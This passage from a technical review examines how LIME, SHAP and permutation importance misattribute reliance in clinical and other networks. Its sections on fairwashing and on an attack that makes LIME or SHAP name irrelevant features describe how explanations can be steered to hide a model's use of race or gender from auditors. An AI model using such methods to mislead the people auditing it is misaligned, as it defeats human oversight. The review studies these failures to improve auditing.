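LIME and SHAP both change a patient's entries and rerun the network, so they should distinguish the network's use of age from its use of blood pressure better than a surrogate fitted to unaltered patient records does. How much better depends on what the analyst substitutes for an entry hidden from the network.

### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a method for explaining one prediction at a time. Suppose a network predicts a high risk for a 75-year-old man with a systolic pressure of 160. The analyst makes many copies of his record, removes random entries from each, and runs the network on every copy. The analyst then fits a linear model that predicts the network's output from which entries remain, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. A large coefficient on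 pressure means the predicted risk fell when pressure was missing.

Write $x$ for the man's record, $z$ for an altered copy, and $z'$ for a list with a 1 for each entry that remains and a 0 for each one removed. The analyst looks for the surrogate $g$ that minimises

$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\left(f(z)-g(z')\right)^2+\Omega(g),\qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $D$ is the distance between the copy and the original, $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance, and $\Omega$ penalizes complexity. In practice Ribeiro and colleagues fix the number of variables, choose them with the lasso, and fit their coefficients by least squares.

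When an analyst fits a surrogate to real patients, limiting the number of variables can make the surrogate substitute one correlated input for another. The risk is lower here because the analyst removes entries at random, so the copies don't reproduce the correlation between age and blood pressure seen in the clinic. But most networks can't run with an empty cell. An analyst can delete a word from a text or, as Ribeiro and colleagues do, grey out patches of an image, but has to replace a missing blood pressure with some number.

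### Kernel SHAP

SHAP takes its rule for dividing credit from the Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for sharing a team's earnings among its members. The inputs are the team and the network's output is what they earn. The analyst reveals the patient's entries one at a time, notes how much each changes the expected output, and averages over every possible order. If $v(S)$ is the expected output when only the entries in the set $S$ are known, and there are $M$ inputs, then input $i$ gets

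$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\left[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\right]$$

The number of sets doubles with each extra input. The 13 inputs of the Cleveland heart data already give 8,192.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that a weighted linear regression produces the same scores, and called the method Kernel SHAP. The steps are almost those of LIME. The analyst hides some of the patient's entries, fills the gaps, records the network's average output, repeats this for many selections, and fits

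$$g(z')=\phi_0+\sum_{i=1}^{M}\phi_i z'_i$$

The main change is in the weights. Lundberg and Lee objected that LIME's weights are chosen by rule of thumb, and derived the only ones that yield Shapley values. A selection that keeps $k$ of the $M$ entries gets a weight of

$$\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{k}\,k\,(M-k)}$$

With four inputs, a selection that keeps one or three of them has a weight of 0.25, and one that keeps two has a weight of 0.125. Selections that keep all or none of the inputs have infinite weight. This forces the surrogate to match the network's output for the patient exactly when all inputs are kept, and to match the average output when none are. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) therefore classes Kernel SHAP as a local function approximation, or local surrogate.

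### Filling in the missing values

Lundberg and Lee defined the expected output in one way and computed it in another. Their definition gives conditional Shapley values, for which the analyst fills the gaps with values typical of patients who share the known entries:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\left[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\right]$$

To make the computation feasible they assumed that the inputs were independent, and filled the gaps with values from patients in general. This gives interventional Shapley values, which some papers call marginal:

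$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\left[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\right]$$

where $\bar S$ is the set of hidden entries. The two agree when the inputs really are independent.

Suppose a network outputs a patient's standardised systolic pressure and ignores her age. Age and pressure have a correlation of 0.8, and the average pressure at each age is 0.8 times that age, with both measured in standard deviations from the mean. The patient is one standard deviation above the mean on both. Given only her age, the conditional method fills in pressures typical of patients her age, so the network's average output is 0.8. The interventional method fills in pressures from patients of all ages, so the average output is 0.

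| Known entries | Expected output, conditional | Expected output, interventional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Age | 0.8 | 0 |
| Pressure | 1 | 1 |
| Age and pressure | 1 | 1 |

There are two orders in which to reveal the entries. For the conditional version, age adds 0.8 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, while pressure adds 1 or 0.2:

$$\phi_{\text{age}}=\tfrac12(0.8+0)=0.4,\qquad \phi_{\text{pressure}}=\tfrac12(1+0.2)=0.6$$

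The interventional scores are 0 for age and 1 for pressure. Kernel SHAP gives the same scores by regression. In the conditional case, it minimises $(0.8-\phi_{\text{age}})^2+(1-\phi_{\text{pressure}})^2$ subject to the scores summing to 1, which again gives 0.4 for age and 0.6 for pressure.

Both pairs of scores add up to 1, the network's exact output for this patient, so matching that output gives no reason to prefer either pair. Similarly, high global fidelity did not show which inputs a network uses.

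The conditional scores can be much further from the truth for discordant patients. A formula for two-input linear models in Rozenfeld (2024), *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, simplifies here to

$$\phi_{\text{age}}=0.4\,a,\qquad \phi_{\text{pressure}}=p-0.4\,a$$

for a patient whose age is $a$ and whose pressure is $p$, both in standard deviations from the mean. Suppose ages average 55 with a standard deviation of 10, and pressures average 130 with a standard deviation of 20. An 80-year-old with a pressure of 150 has $a=2.5$ and $p=1$, so age gets a score of 1 and pressure gets 0. The network uses nothing but pressure, and the conditional scores, correctly calculated, give all the credit to age.

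### The dispute over unused inputs

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, object to conditional scores because they can be nonzero for an input the model does not use. In their example, two inputs are always equal, both 0 in half the cases and both 1 in the rest. The model outputs the first and does not use the second. When both are 1, the output is 0.5 above average, and the conditional method gives each input 0.25.

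The argument for the interventional version distinguishes a patient's real attributes from the numbers entered into the network. Ageing may raise a patient's blood pressure, but changing the number in the age column does not change the number in the pressure column. To find out how the age entry affects the output, the analyst should therefore set it and let the other entries vary as they usually do across the population, which is what the interventional formula does. On this view, Lundberg and Lee's shortcut was the right method, and later attempts to improve SHAP by restoring the correlations made it worse.

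Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found the same fault using medical data. They fitted a lasso regression to ten measurements on 442 diabetes patients to predict how far the disease would progress in a year. The regression used only body mass index, blood pressure and one blood test, but the conditional method also credited the other seven measurements, which had weights of zero. They point out that an auditor could wrongly conclude from such scores that a model uses a forbidden variable.

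Conditional scores are hard to estimate. The obvious way to find patients who share the known values is to search the data for exact matches. But if no two patients share a value for any input, the only match for a patient is herself, so all her inputs get the same score, whatever the model does. Accepting near matches avoids this, but the scores then depend on how close a match has to be.

Rozenfeld gives another reason to distrust the conditional scores. With two inputs, they are the average of the scores under two opposite causal assumptions. In the example above, if age affects blood pressure, age gets 0.8 and blood pressure gets 0.2. If blood pressure affects age, age gets 0 and blood pressure gets 1. The average is 0.4 for age and 0.6 for blood pressure, which gives half the weight to the impossible assumption that high blood pressure makes people older.

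The objection to interventional scores is that computing them requires made-up patients. An analyst might combine the age of a 90-year-old with the heart rate and cholesterol of a 19-year-old athlete. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, call this a garbage-in-garbage-out problem, because the network's training data did not include such cases and its outputs for them may be arbitrary.

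A small example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that half of all patients are young with low pressure, half are old with high pressure, and there are no others. The network outputs 0 for the young patients and 1 for the old ones. Let $c$ be its output for an old patient with low pressure and $d$ its output for a young patient with high pressure. The interventional scores for an old patient with high pressure are

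$$\phi_{\text{age}}=\tfrac14(1+c-d),\qquad \phi_{\text{pressure}}=\tfrac14(1-c+d)$$

If $c=0$ and $d=1$, pressure gets all the credit, and if $c=1$ and $d=0$, age does. These scores depend entirely on two outputs that no patient will ever receive. The conditional scores are 0.25 each in both cases, because they depend only on the network's outputs for real patients.

Frye and colleagues conclude from an experiment that interventional scores can hide a bias. They trained a neural network to predict from census data whether people earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The new network made the same prediction as the old one for 98.5 percent of the data. Its interventional score for sex was zero, while its conditional scores were similar to the original network's. The worry is fair if the concern is outcomes, since the two networks treat people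 almost identically. But if the penalty worked, the second network ignores the sex entry and gets the same information from other entries, so a score of zero correctly describes its reliance on that entry.

They also report a simulation in which they knew which five of 20 features made a case an outlier. Interventional scores failed to rank those five highest in a quarter to two-thirds of cases, depending on the noise, and conditional scores did far better. The artificial cases used to compute interventional scores were often outliers themselves, so the detector flagged patterns that the analyst had created. The simulation is good evidence that off-distribution inputs can distort a score, but weaker evidence about which features the detector relied on, because the scores were checked against how the data were made rather than what the detector used.

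### Describing the model or the data

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek, Lundberg and Lee (2020) reply that each version suits a different purpose. They recommend interventional scores for describing a particular model and conditional scores for learning about the world from it.

They tested the first recommendation on a logistic regression that predicted loan defaults. For each applicant, they ranked the features by score and replaced up to ten of them, in that order, with their average values. The predicted risk fell much further with the interventional ranking, because the conditional ranking gave high places to features that the model barely used. To test the other recommendation, they took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. For a lasso model, conditional scores identified more of the 40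 than interventional scores did. The lasso tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest, so spreading the credit across the group recovered some of the genes that the model had left out.

In a third example, closer to cardiology, Chen and colleagues predicted five-year mortality for 25,535 people in an American health survey with a linear model of age, income, systolic pressure and waist circumference. They then calculated scores for body mass index, which the model did not receive, and found an interventional score of zero but a nonzero conditional score. They suggest that a nonzero conditional score could help detect a model that depends on an excluded variable through others, but acknowledge that an ordinary correlation between the variable and the output could also produce one.

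Given Chen and colleagues' reply, interventional scores are the right version for measuring reliance, because reliance is a property of the model. If the network ignores an input, that input's interventional score is always zero, apart from sampling error. A score clearly different from zero therefore shows that the output depends on the input for some combination of values. However, there may be no real patient with that combination, and in the example with $c$ and $d$ there is none.

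An input can score zero for one patient even if the network uses it. In a linear model, the interventional score is the input's weight times the difference between the patient's value and the average, so a patient with average pressure gets a score of zero for pressure even if the network uses nothing else. Analysts should look at many patients before concluding that an input doesn't matter.

Theorists still define SHAP in both ways. Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Feature Attribution for Multi-Output Prediction*, describe it in terms of conditional expectations. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), existing software for conditional importance scores does not supply confidence intervals with established guarantees, and recent releases of widely used software default to the interventional version. Someone who reads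 only that a clinical paper "used SHAP" may therefore assume the wrong version. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends that every paper state which version it computed, and says this choice is often the most consequential one in the analysis.

Clarity is a poor guide to choosing a method. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts gave the highest clarity rating to a method that draws each hidden entry independently. This breaks the correlations among hidden entries as well as those between hidden and known ones, so it produces even more off-distribution inputs than the usual interventional method.

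### SHAP on a global surrogate

Because an ECG network doesn't take age or blood pressure as inputs, an analyst who wants SHAP scores for them may run SHAP on a global surrogate. The scores then describe the surrogate, so if it relies on one input in place of a correlated one, the scores reflect that substitution. Conditional SHAP can add further substitutions by crediting inputs that the surrogate doesn't use but that are correlated with ones it does.

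The retinal example with the noisy cuff reading, in which the network ignored age, illustrates both errors. For a patient whose standardised age and cuff reading both equal 1, interventional SHAP on the best linear surrogate returns the surrogate's weights, 0.59 for the reading and 0.33 for age. These scores describe the surrogate correctly but not the network. If inputs and outputs follow a joint normal distribution, the conditional scores are 0.46 for both inputs, so age appears to matter as much as blood pressure even though the network does not use it.

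The mistake is already in the surrogate, so a better SHAP algorithm would not help. A SHAP chart computed on the surrogate would also look the same as one computed on the network, so researchers who present SHAP scores for a signal network should state which model they ran SHAP on.

### Permutation importance

LIME and SHAP explain single predictions, while permutation importance scores an input over a whole data set. Leo Breiman introduced permutation importance in 2001 for random forests. The score is the drop in the model's accuracy when the analyst shuffles that input's column. Fisher and colleagues use the same shuffling to compute model reliance.

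Shuffling one column while leaving the others in place creates impossible patients, as interventional SHAP does. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) gives the example of retired children. The usual remedy is to shuffle only among patients who are similar in other respects, so that a 75-year-old gets the blood pressure of another person of about 75. In simulations reported in *TRIP* (2025), correlated features scored much higher under the ordinary shuffle than under the restricted one, while independent features scored about the same under both. *TRIP* attributes the difference to extrapolation.

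But the restricted shuffle lowers the scores of correlated inputs even when the model extrapolates perfectly. Take the network that outputs standardised pressure. An ordinary shuffle of pressure changes its output by a mean square of 2. A shuffle among patients of the same age changes it by only $2(1-0.8^2)=0.72$ when the correlation between age and pressure is 0.8, and by about 0.2 when it is 0.95, although the output depends only on pressure in every case. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) explains that the restricted shuffle estimates how much accuracy would fall if someone dropped the variable and refitted the model, which is very little when another variable can replace it. Both shuffles give age a score of zero because the network doesn't use it, which makes the restricted shuffle safer than conditional SHAP in this respect.

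Some researchers say the ordinary shuffle overstates the importance of correlated inputs, and others say it understates it, because they judge the scores by different standards. If a model divides its weight between two similar proteins, shuffling either one reduces its accuracy only slightly, because the model can still use the other. A low score for each protein is a reasonable description of that model, but it would mislead a biologist looking for causes of disease, because either protein alone might predict the disease well.

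### Two corrections tested on cardiovascular data

Pereira, Stroes and colleagues (2022) argue in *Covered Information Disentanglement* that shuffling an input measures only the information it does not share with the other inputs, and they try to add the shared part back. They estimate which variables depend directly on which, and use this to estimate how much of each input's information about the outcome the other inputs also carry, or "cover". They then calculate what the permutation score would have been without the overlap. If a protein scores 0.02 and the other proteins cover three-quarters of its information, the corrected score is 0.08, leaving aside a scaling constant.

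After recovering a known ranking in simulated data, they applied the method to EPIC-Norfolk, a British population study. For 100 people who had a heart attack within 1,500 days of giving blood, they predicted the number of days until the attack. The model was a survival version of gradient boosting, which adds together many small decision trees, and its inputs were 50 preselected proteins. Over 100 random splits of the data, the correction moved TRAIL-R2, PSP-D and IL2-RA up two or more places in the ranking, SELL down five and PCOLCE down seven.

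Pereira and colleagues tested the new ranking in two ways. First, cardiovascular experts commented on it, and earlier studies had linked the three promoted proteins, but not the two demoted ones, to death or heart disease. Second, they retrained the model on many subsets of the proteins and checked whether subsets with higher total importance predicted better. The correlation was 0.879 for the corrected scores and 0.870 for ordinary permutation importance. When they retrained on each method's top 10 to 35 proteins, the mean squared error was 0.280 with the correction and 0.282 without it, and both figures varied by about 0.01. These differences are too small to show that the correction helps. Even a large improvement would have shown only that the chosen proteins are useful to newly trained models, not which proteins the original model relied on.

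In *Characterizing the contribution of dependent features in XAI methods*, Salih, Boscolo Galazzo and colleagues (2023) propose a correction for SHAP. They took nine measures from heart MRI scans of 2,000 people in UK Biobank, including the mass of the left ventricle (one of the heart's two main pumping chambers) and the volumes of both ventricles. They then trained five kinds of classifier, none of them a neural network, to tell men from women. All five were about 84 percent accurate, and SHAP ranked left ventricular mass first for each, but no two rankings were the same.

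The method removes the top-ranked measure, retrains the classifier, runs SHAP again, and repeats until two measures remain. In each round, every remaining measure is scored as its rank divided by the number of measures left. The final ranking orders the measures by total score, lowest first. If removing one measure moves a correlated one straight to the top, the two therefore end up close together in the final ranking. In the decision tree, the volume of the full left ventricle ranked last of nine measures under SHAP and fourth after the correction.

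To check their correction, Salih and colleagues replaced the nine measures with four uncorrelated combinations of them. The correction then left the SHAP ranking unchanged in four of the five classifiers, as it should if it responds only to correlation. To test biological plausibility, they also compared the original and corrected rankings with published differences between male and female hearts. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.38 for the SHAP ranking and 0.61 for the corrected ranking.

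That comparison uses the lists from the decision tree. Nine measures make 36 pairs, and the rise in tau means that 29 pairs were in the published order instead of 25. Salih and colleagues also print rankings for the other classifiers, and the same count rises for all of them, by between one pair for the random forest and six for the support vector classifier. However, the five classifiers use data from the same patients, so they are not five independent tests.

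### Biological plausibility as a test

The published sex differences describe hearts, not which measures a classifier uses. The five classifiers may well have relied on different measures to reach the same accuracy, and if so, an accurate method should produce five different rankings. Comparing all of them with one biological list penalises a method for reporting those differences. Retraining has a similar effect, because the scores after the first round describe new classifiers that never saw the removed measures.

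An explanation's plausibility is most misleading when a network uses a shortcut. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about atheism from messages about Christianity, and it was right on 94 percent of new messages. LIME's explanation featured "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training messages, and 99 percent of those were about atheism. The explanation was implausible because the classifier was bad, and an analyst who rejected it in favour of one with religious words would have missed the fault.

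A surrogate that replaces a shortcut with blood pressure will look more plausible to a cardiologist than one that reports the shortcut. Correlation makes this problem worse because almost any measure that rises with age has a published link to heart disease. Expert opinion can still help researchers decide which proteins to study next or notice that an explanation is odd enough to investigate. To find out whether the network relies on an input, researchers have to change that input or compare the explanation with a network whose inputs are already known.

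## Experiments in which the inputs used are known

Researchers can be certain which inputs a model uses if they write its rules themselves, or if they alter its training data so that only one cue predicts the answer. They can then compare an explanation with the inputs the model uses. Most of these experiments use records of bail, income or insurance, or pictures of birds and coloured shapes, though a few use medical images.

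### Surrogates built to hide race and gender

Lakkaraju and Bastani used the records of about 32,000 defendants whom US state courts released on bail between 1990 and 2009. The records had 37 features, covering demographics, home life, the current charge and criminal history. A defendant counted as risky if he or she had fled or committed a new crime.

Lakkaraju and Bastani first asked 47 law students which features a bail model should use. The students objected most to race and gender and most strongly favored prior jail terms and prior failures to appear in court. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender, ignored prior jail terms and failures to appear, and classified 83.3 percent of held-out defendants correctly. The model was a set of nested if-then rules rather than a neural network, so that people could read and judge it directly.

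They fitted three surrogates, which were also sets of rules, and steered each one towards or away from these four features. In the main study, 41 of the students each saw the model or one of the surrogates, assigned at random, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the student saw | Names race and gender | Names jail terms and missed court dates | Fidelity | Students who trusted the model |
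|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| First surrogate | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Second surrogate | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Third surrogate | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

The students had read a warning that the explanations were correlational, not causal, but were evidently misled anyway. Their written reasons mostly concerned whether race and gender appeared in the explanations.

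Each group had only about ten students. The 9.1 percent must be one student out of eleven, so if one more student had trusted the model itself, the third surrogate would have made trust about five times more likely instead of 9.8 times. But the gap between 9.1 and 88 percent is too wide to plausibly be chance, even in groups this small.

All three surrogates misrepresented the model. The first included race and gender, but also jail terms and missed court dates, which the model did not use. Its predictions differed from the model's for about 90 of roughly 8,000 test defendants, compared with about 145 for the third surrogate. An analyst who chose by fidelity would therefore have picked the surrogate that revealed the use of race, but many would consider the margin trivial.

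Lakkaraju and Bastani showed that a surrogate can match a model on 98 percent of real cases while leaving out inputs the model uses, as the theorems behind their study predict. They did not show how often this happens by accident, because they steered every surrogate they reported. Estimating that would require fitting unsteered surrogates to many models with known inputs and counting how many indicate the wrong inputs.

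The remaining six students could query the model interactively, for example to see how it made predictions for defendants of different races. Only one of them trusted the model. Six people are too few to establish that interactive querying works, and it could also make a model appear to use race when it does not. Rules fitted separately to each race can differ because the defendants differ in other ways.

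### Fairwashing

In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) introduced the title word to mean promoting the false impression that a model respects ethical values. Using US census records and criminal records from Florida, they found simple rule lists that closely matched an unfair model but treated groups much more equally. A company could show an auditor one of these lists instead of the model.

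They measured unfairness by the gap between two groups in the share of people who receive a given prediction. With $\hat Y$ for the prediction and $G$ for the group, it is

$$\left|P(\hat Y=1\mid G=0)-P(\hat Y=1\mid G=1)\right|$$

Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, repeated the work with four data sets, four measures of unfairness and four kinds of model, including neural networks. They looked for logistic regressions less than half as unfair as the model they were meant to explain, and found them in every case. These surrogates' fidelity was above 92 percent for predicting income, 96 percent for bank marketing, 90 percent for credit default and 81 percent for reoffending.

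Fidelity hardly suffers because few predictions have to change. On the income data, the neural network predicted high earnings for men more often than for women, by 16 percentage points. If a third of the people are women, predicting high earnings for another 8 percent of the women would halve the gap and change less than 3 percent of all predictions.

Aïvodji and colleagues found that a surrogate tailored to one group of people had about the same fidelity for people it had not been fitted to. Its fidelity was also about the same when they measured it against a different model trained for the same task. They concluded that an auditor cannot reliably detect fairwashing by watching for changes in fidelity.

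A fairwashed surrogate can use every input, including sex, and still produce a smaller gap than the network does. These results therefore concern who receives which prediction, and not directly which inputs the surrogate uses. They are relevant to substitution because they show how much someone with a stake in the result can alter a surrogate without losing much fidelity. Like the bail study, they don't show what an analyst with no such stake would produce.

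Aïvodji and colleagues had more success with a method that computes the range of unfairness among all high-fidelity surrogates. This range resembles the range of model reliance that Fisher and colleagues proposed. If it is wide, low unfairness in any one surrogate is weak evidence that the model is fair. The range measures the opportunity for deception, so a wide one does not prove that anyone cheated.

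*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) also considers local explanations. It starts with a model that bases its decisions only on a protected feature, such as race. It adds two altered versions, based on an attack that Slack and colleagues published in 2019, which make almost the same decisions about real people but lead LIME or SHAP to name irrelevant features. The paper uses the three models to test scores meant to measure the quality of an explanation. A good score should rate the correct explanation highly for all three, which is hard because their predictions for real people barely differ.

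### Cues planted in photographs

Another way to know what a network uses is to plant a cue in its training data, such as a watermark on every picture of one class. This alone is not enough, because the network may still recognise the object. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, checked an earlier experiment in which the background of a photograph perfectly predicted whether the animal was a dog or a bird. A network trained on those pictures did well with the background alone, but also with the animal alone, so the claim that a correct explanation must highlight only the background was unfounded.

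Zhou and colleagues solved this by scrambling the labels. They kept each picture's label with probability $r$, flipped it otherwise, and only then added a cue that matched the new label. A network that ignores the cue can expect an accuracy of at most

$$\max(r,\,1-r)$$

With $r=0.5$ the bird in the picture says nothing about the label, so a network that scores 95 percent must be using the cue.

They trained 100 networks on pairs of similar bird species, with 1,000 training photographs of each species. The cue was a blur, a change in brightness or hue, pixel noise or a watermark, and it appeared in only one of the two classes. Seventy percent of the networks exceeded 95 percent accuracy on new pictures. For these, Zhou and colleagues calculated how much of the explanation fell on the altered region $F$. If $s_i$ is the score of pixel $i$ and the picture has $D$ pixels, this share is

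$$\frac{\sum_{i\in F}|s_i|}{\sum_{i=1}^{D}|s_i|}$$

The share of credit that an explanation gives to the altered region should be close to 100 percent, because the rest of the picture carried no information about the label. SHAP did best of the five methods tested, which also included LIME, but its share averaged only 69 percent when the altered region covered 40 percent of the picture. Scores scattered at random would have averaged 40 percent, so SHAP was well above chance, but it gave nearly a third of its credit to uninformative parts of the picture.

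The explanation methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. If a network classifies a picture as negative because the corner has no watermark, the explanation should highlight the empty corner. LIME can remove a watermark by hiding part of the picture, but hiding an empty corner does not add one. The same problem could arise with a clinical network that predicts a low risk because a sign of disease is missing.

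People most need an explanation method for less visible cues, since they can spot a large watermark themselves. SHAP assigned higher attributions to larger watermarks than to smaller ones, and the other combinations of method and cue showed no consistent trend.

With $r=0.5$ the planted cue was unrelated to everything else in the picture, which makes the test easier in one respect than clinical data. Zhou and colleagues also trained 120 networks with $r$ from 0.5 to 1, so that both the bird and the cue could predict the label. They used Shapley values to work out what share of the credit the cue deserves. For a perfect classifier whose accuracy from the bird alone is at most $r$, the share is at least

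$$1.5-r$$

At $r=0.8$, for instance, the cue should get at least 70 percent of the credit. The credit SHAP gave the watermark fell as $r$ rose, as it should. For other kinds of cue, even SHAP did not show this trend. So an analyst who defines credit correctly could still get the wrong answer from the software on high-dimensional images.

In an experiment on beer reviews, researchers assigned positive and negative labels at random, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. Because the labels were random, the network could only reach its 97 percent accuracy by using these words. Many researchers use attention weights to judge which inputs are important to a network. Here, these words received 8.6 percent of the total attention weight and made up 7.9 percent of the text, so the weights were almost useless as an explanation.

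Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers test an explanation method before using it on the real model. To do this, a developer trains another model that is certain to use a known feature and checks that the method finds it.

### Cues that the user does not suspect

A hospital usually does not know which cue to look for, as a developer does in a dry run. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, therefore asked whether explanations reveal a planted cue to someone with no reason to suspect it. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. In the hand X-rays, the networks assigned each child to one of five bone-age groups, and the cue was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

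To test directly whether a network relied on a cue, the researchers added the cue to pictures that the network had assigned to other classes. They called the network spurious if it reassigned more than 85 percent of these pictures to the class associated with the cue, and normal if it reassigned fewer than 10 percent for every cue.

The experiments tested four methods that highlight influential pixels, one that measures the effect of a named concept, and one that ranks the training pictures that most influenced a prediction. None of the six is a surrogate explanation. The pixel methods were scored by image similarity, where 1 means identical and 0.5 to 0.7 counts as moderate. When a spurious network was given a hand X-ray with the tag, the highlighted pixels matched the tag with scores of 0.65 to 0.81, a fair success for people who already suspect the tag.

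But the scores were still 0.46 to 0.61 when a normal network, which did not rely on the tag, was given the same tagged X-rays. Someone who looked at these pictures could easily have concluded, wrongly, that it did. None of the pixel methods reliably detected the blurred background in spurious networks, which agrees with what Zhou and colleagues found for less visible cues.

Adebayo and colleagues represented the unsuspecting user by comparing the explanations from normal and spurious networks for X-rays without any tag. They conclude that the pixel methods give no sign of the problem in this situation, but the figures are less clear. For three of the four methods, the similarity for the hand X-rays was only 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak on their own scale, so the explanations did differ. However, two separately trained networks may produce different explanations for many reasons, and a user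 with only one network has nothing to compare it with.

Their experiment with people is more informative. They asked 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Participants who had not heard about possible cues gave the spurious classifier a median of 4 without an explanation and 3 with each of the three kinds of explanation. For the normal classifier, the medians were 4 or 3. The explanations made people a little more doubtful, but not enough to reject the faulty model. Even among participants who had heard about the cues, only those using the concept-based method rejected it, with a median of 2.

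An ordinary clinical surrogate is likely to do worse here because it has no column for a hospital tag. If one hospital treats younger children, the surrogate will attribute some of the tag's influence to age, and its output will not show that a tag exists.

### Suppressor variables

Wilming, Haufe and other researchers have tested explanations with suppressor variables. These are inputs that say nothing about the outcome by themselves but help a model remove noise from another input. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives a simple example with a signal $s$ and a disturbance $d$:

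$$x_1=s+d,\qquad x_2=d,\qquad s=x_1-x_2$$

In a medical version, let $s$ be a patient's true blood pressure and $d$ the error of a badly calibrated cuff. The first column holds the cuff's reading, $s + d$, and the second holds $d$, which a technician has measured. The cuff error is unrelated to the patient's health, but a good network still subtracts it from the reading, which gives the two columns weights of 1 and −1.

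The researchers consider it a mistake for an explanation to credit $x_2$. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) treats a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the outcome. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) reports that various popular methods consistently fail to meet this standard, and *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) provides code for generating test data.

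These methods are right by the standard of reliance. If someone changes only the recorded cuff error, the network's output changes by the same amount, so the network relies on that input. An analyst should therefore not reject a method for failing a suppressor test if the question is what the network uses.

Suppressors can also cause substitution in a surrogate. The cuff error has no correlation with the network's output, so an analyst who first discards variables uncorrelated with the output will discard it. Suppose $s$ and $d$ both have a variance of 1, and age has a correlation of 0.8 with true pressure and none with the cuff error. With all three columns available, a linear surrogate recovers the network exactly and gives age no weight. Without the cuff error, the best weights are

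$$b_{\text{reading}}=\frac{0.36}{1.36}\approx0.26,\qquad b_{\text{age}}=\frac{0.8}{1.36}\approx0.59$$

and R-squared is about 0.74. Age now appears to be the main input, although the network ignores it. This is the same calculation as for a noisy blood pressure reading, with the discarded column as the source of the noise.

### High fidelity without the network's accuracy

A surrogate might reproduce most of a network's outputs but miss the part that makes the network better than a simple model. Eshbaugh (2025) looked for this in *Faithful to What?* by comparing three models on each data set: a linear regression trained on the real outcomes, a neural network, and a linear surrogate fitted to the network. The paper measures fidelity as the R-squared between the surrogate and the network.

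On a data set of medical insurance costs, the surrogate's fidelity was 0.92, meaning that it missed 8 percent of the variation in the network's outputs. Its R-squared for the actual costs was 0.67, compared with 0.87 for the network and 0.78 for the ordinary linear regression, which did not use the network.

This is surprising, because a linear regression fitted to the network's outputs should give the same weights as one fitted to the real costs of the same people, unless the network's errors are correlated with the inputs. The surrogate probably reproduced some of the network's systematic errors without the nonlinear detail that compensated for them, although differences between the training and test samples could also contribute. If so, its weights don't describe either the costs or the network very well.

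The result did not hold in the Cleveland heart data, where the tree that Craven and Shavlik extracted from a network kept most of the network's advantage over a conventional tree. We cannot tell from one insurance data set which outcome is more common. A loss of accuracy also does not prove that a surrogate identifies the wrong inputs, and Eshbaugh did not test whether the surrogate did.

A test on artificial data does show a failure of this kind. The outcome was $x\sin(x)$ plus a little noise, for $x$ between −4 and 4. The network learned it almost perfectly, with an R-squared of 0.98. Because the curve is symmetrical around zero, the best straight line through it is flat, so the surrogate gives essentially no weight to $x$, the only input. The surrogate's fidelity was −0.01, which is low enough to warn of the failure here.

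The third data set, of house prices in California, shows that fidelity can stay the same while the network becomes unreliable. Eshbaugh trained the network on areas in the middle 80 percent of the income range. Fidelity was about 0.65 both there and in the richest tenth, though it fell to about 0.29 in the poorest tenth. The surrogate's typical prediction error was 0.199 higher than the network's in the middle range, but 0.086 lower in the richest tenth. A hospital that applies a network to a new group of patients could likewise find the surrogate as faithful as before and fail to notice that the network no longer works well.

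### Copies of networks for medical images

Eshbaugh's linear surrogates were much simpler than the networks they explained, which leaves open whether a more complex surrogate would settle which account is right. Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026), in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, studied copies of models that had the same architecture as the originals. People who steal a model make such copies by training a new network on the original's outputs, which is also how an analyst fits a surrogate.

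For each data set, they trained an original network and used a separate fifth of the data to train a copy. They then produced thousands of slightly different versions of the copy by randomly switching off between 1 and 10 percent of its units, with 5,000 versions at each of ten settings. Let $h_0$ be the copy, $h$ one of its versions, $\mathcal{S}$ the set of versions and $n$ the number of test cases. They calculated

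$$\text{discrepancy}=\max_{h\in\mathcal{S}}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{I}\left[h(x_i)\ne h_0(x_i)\right]$$

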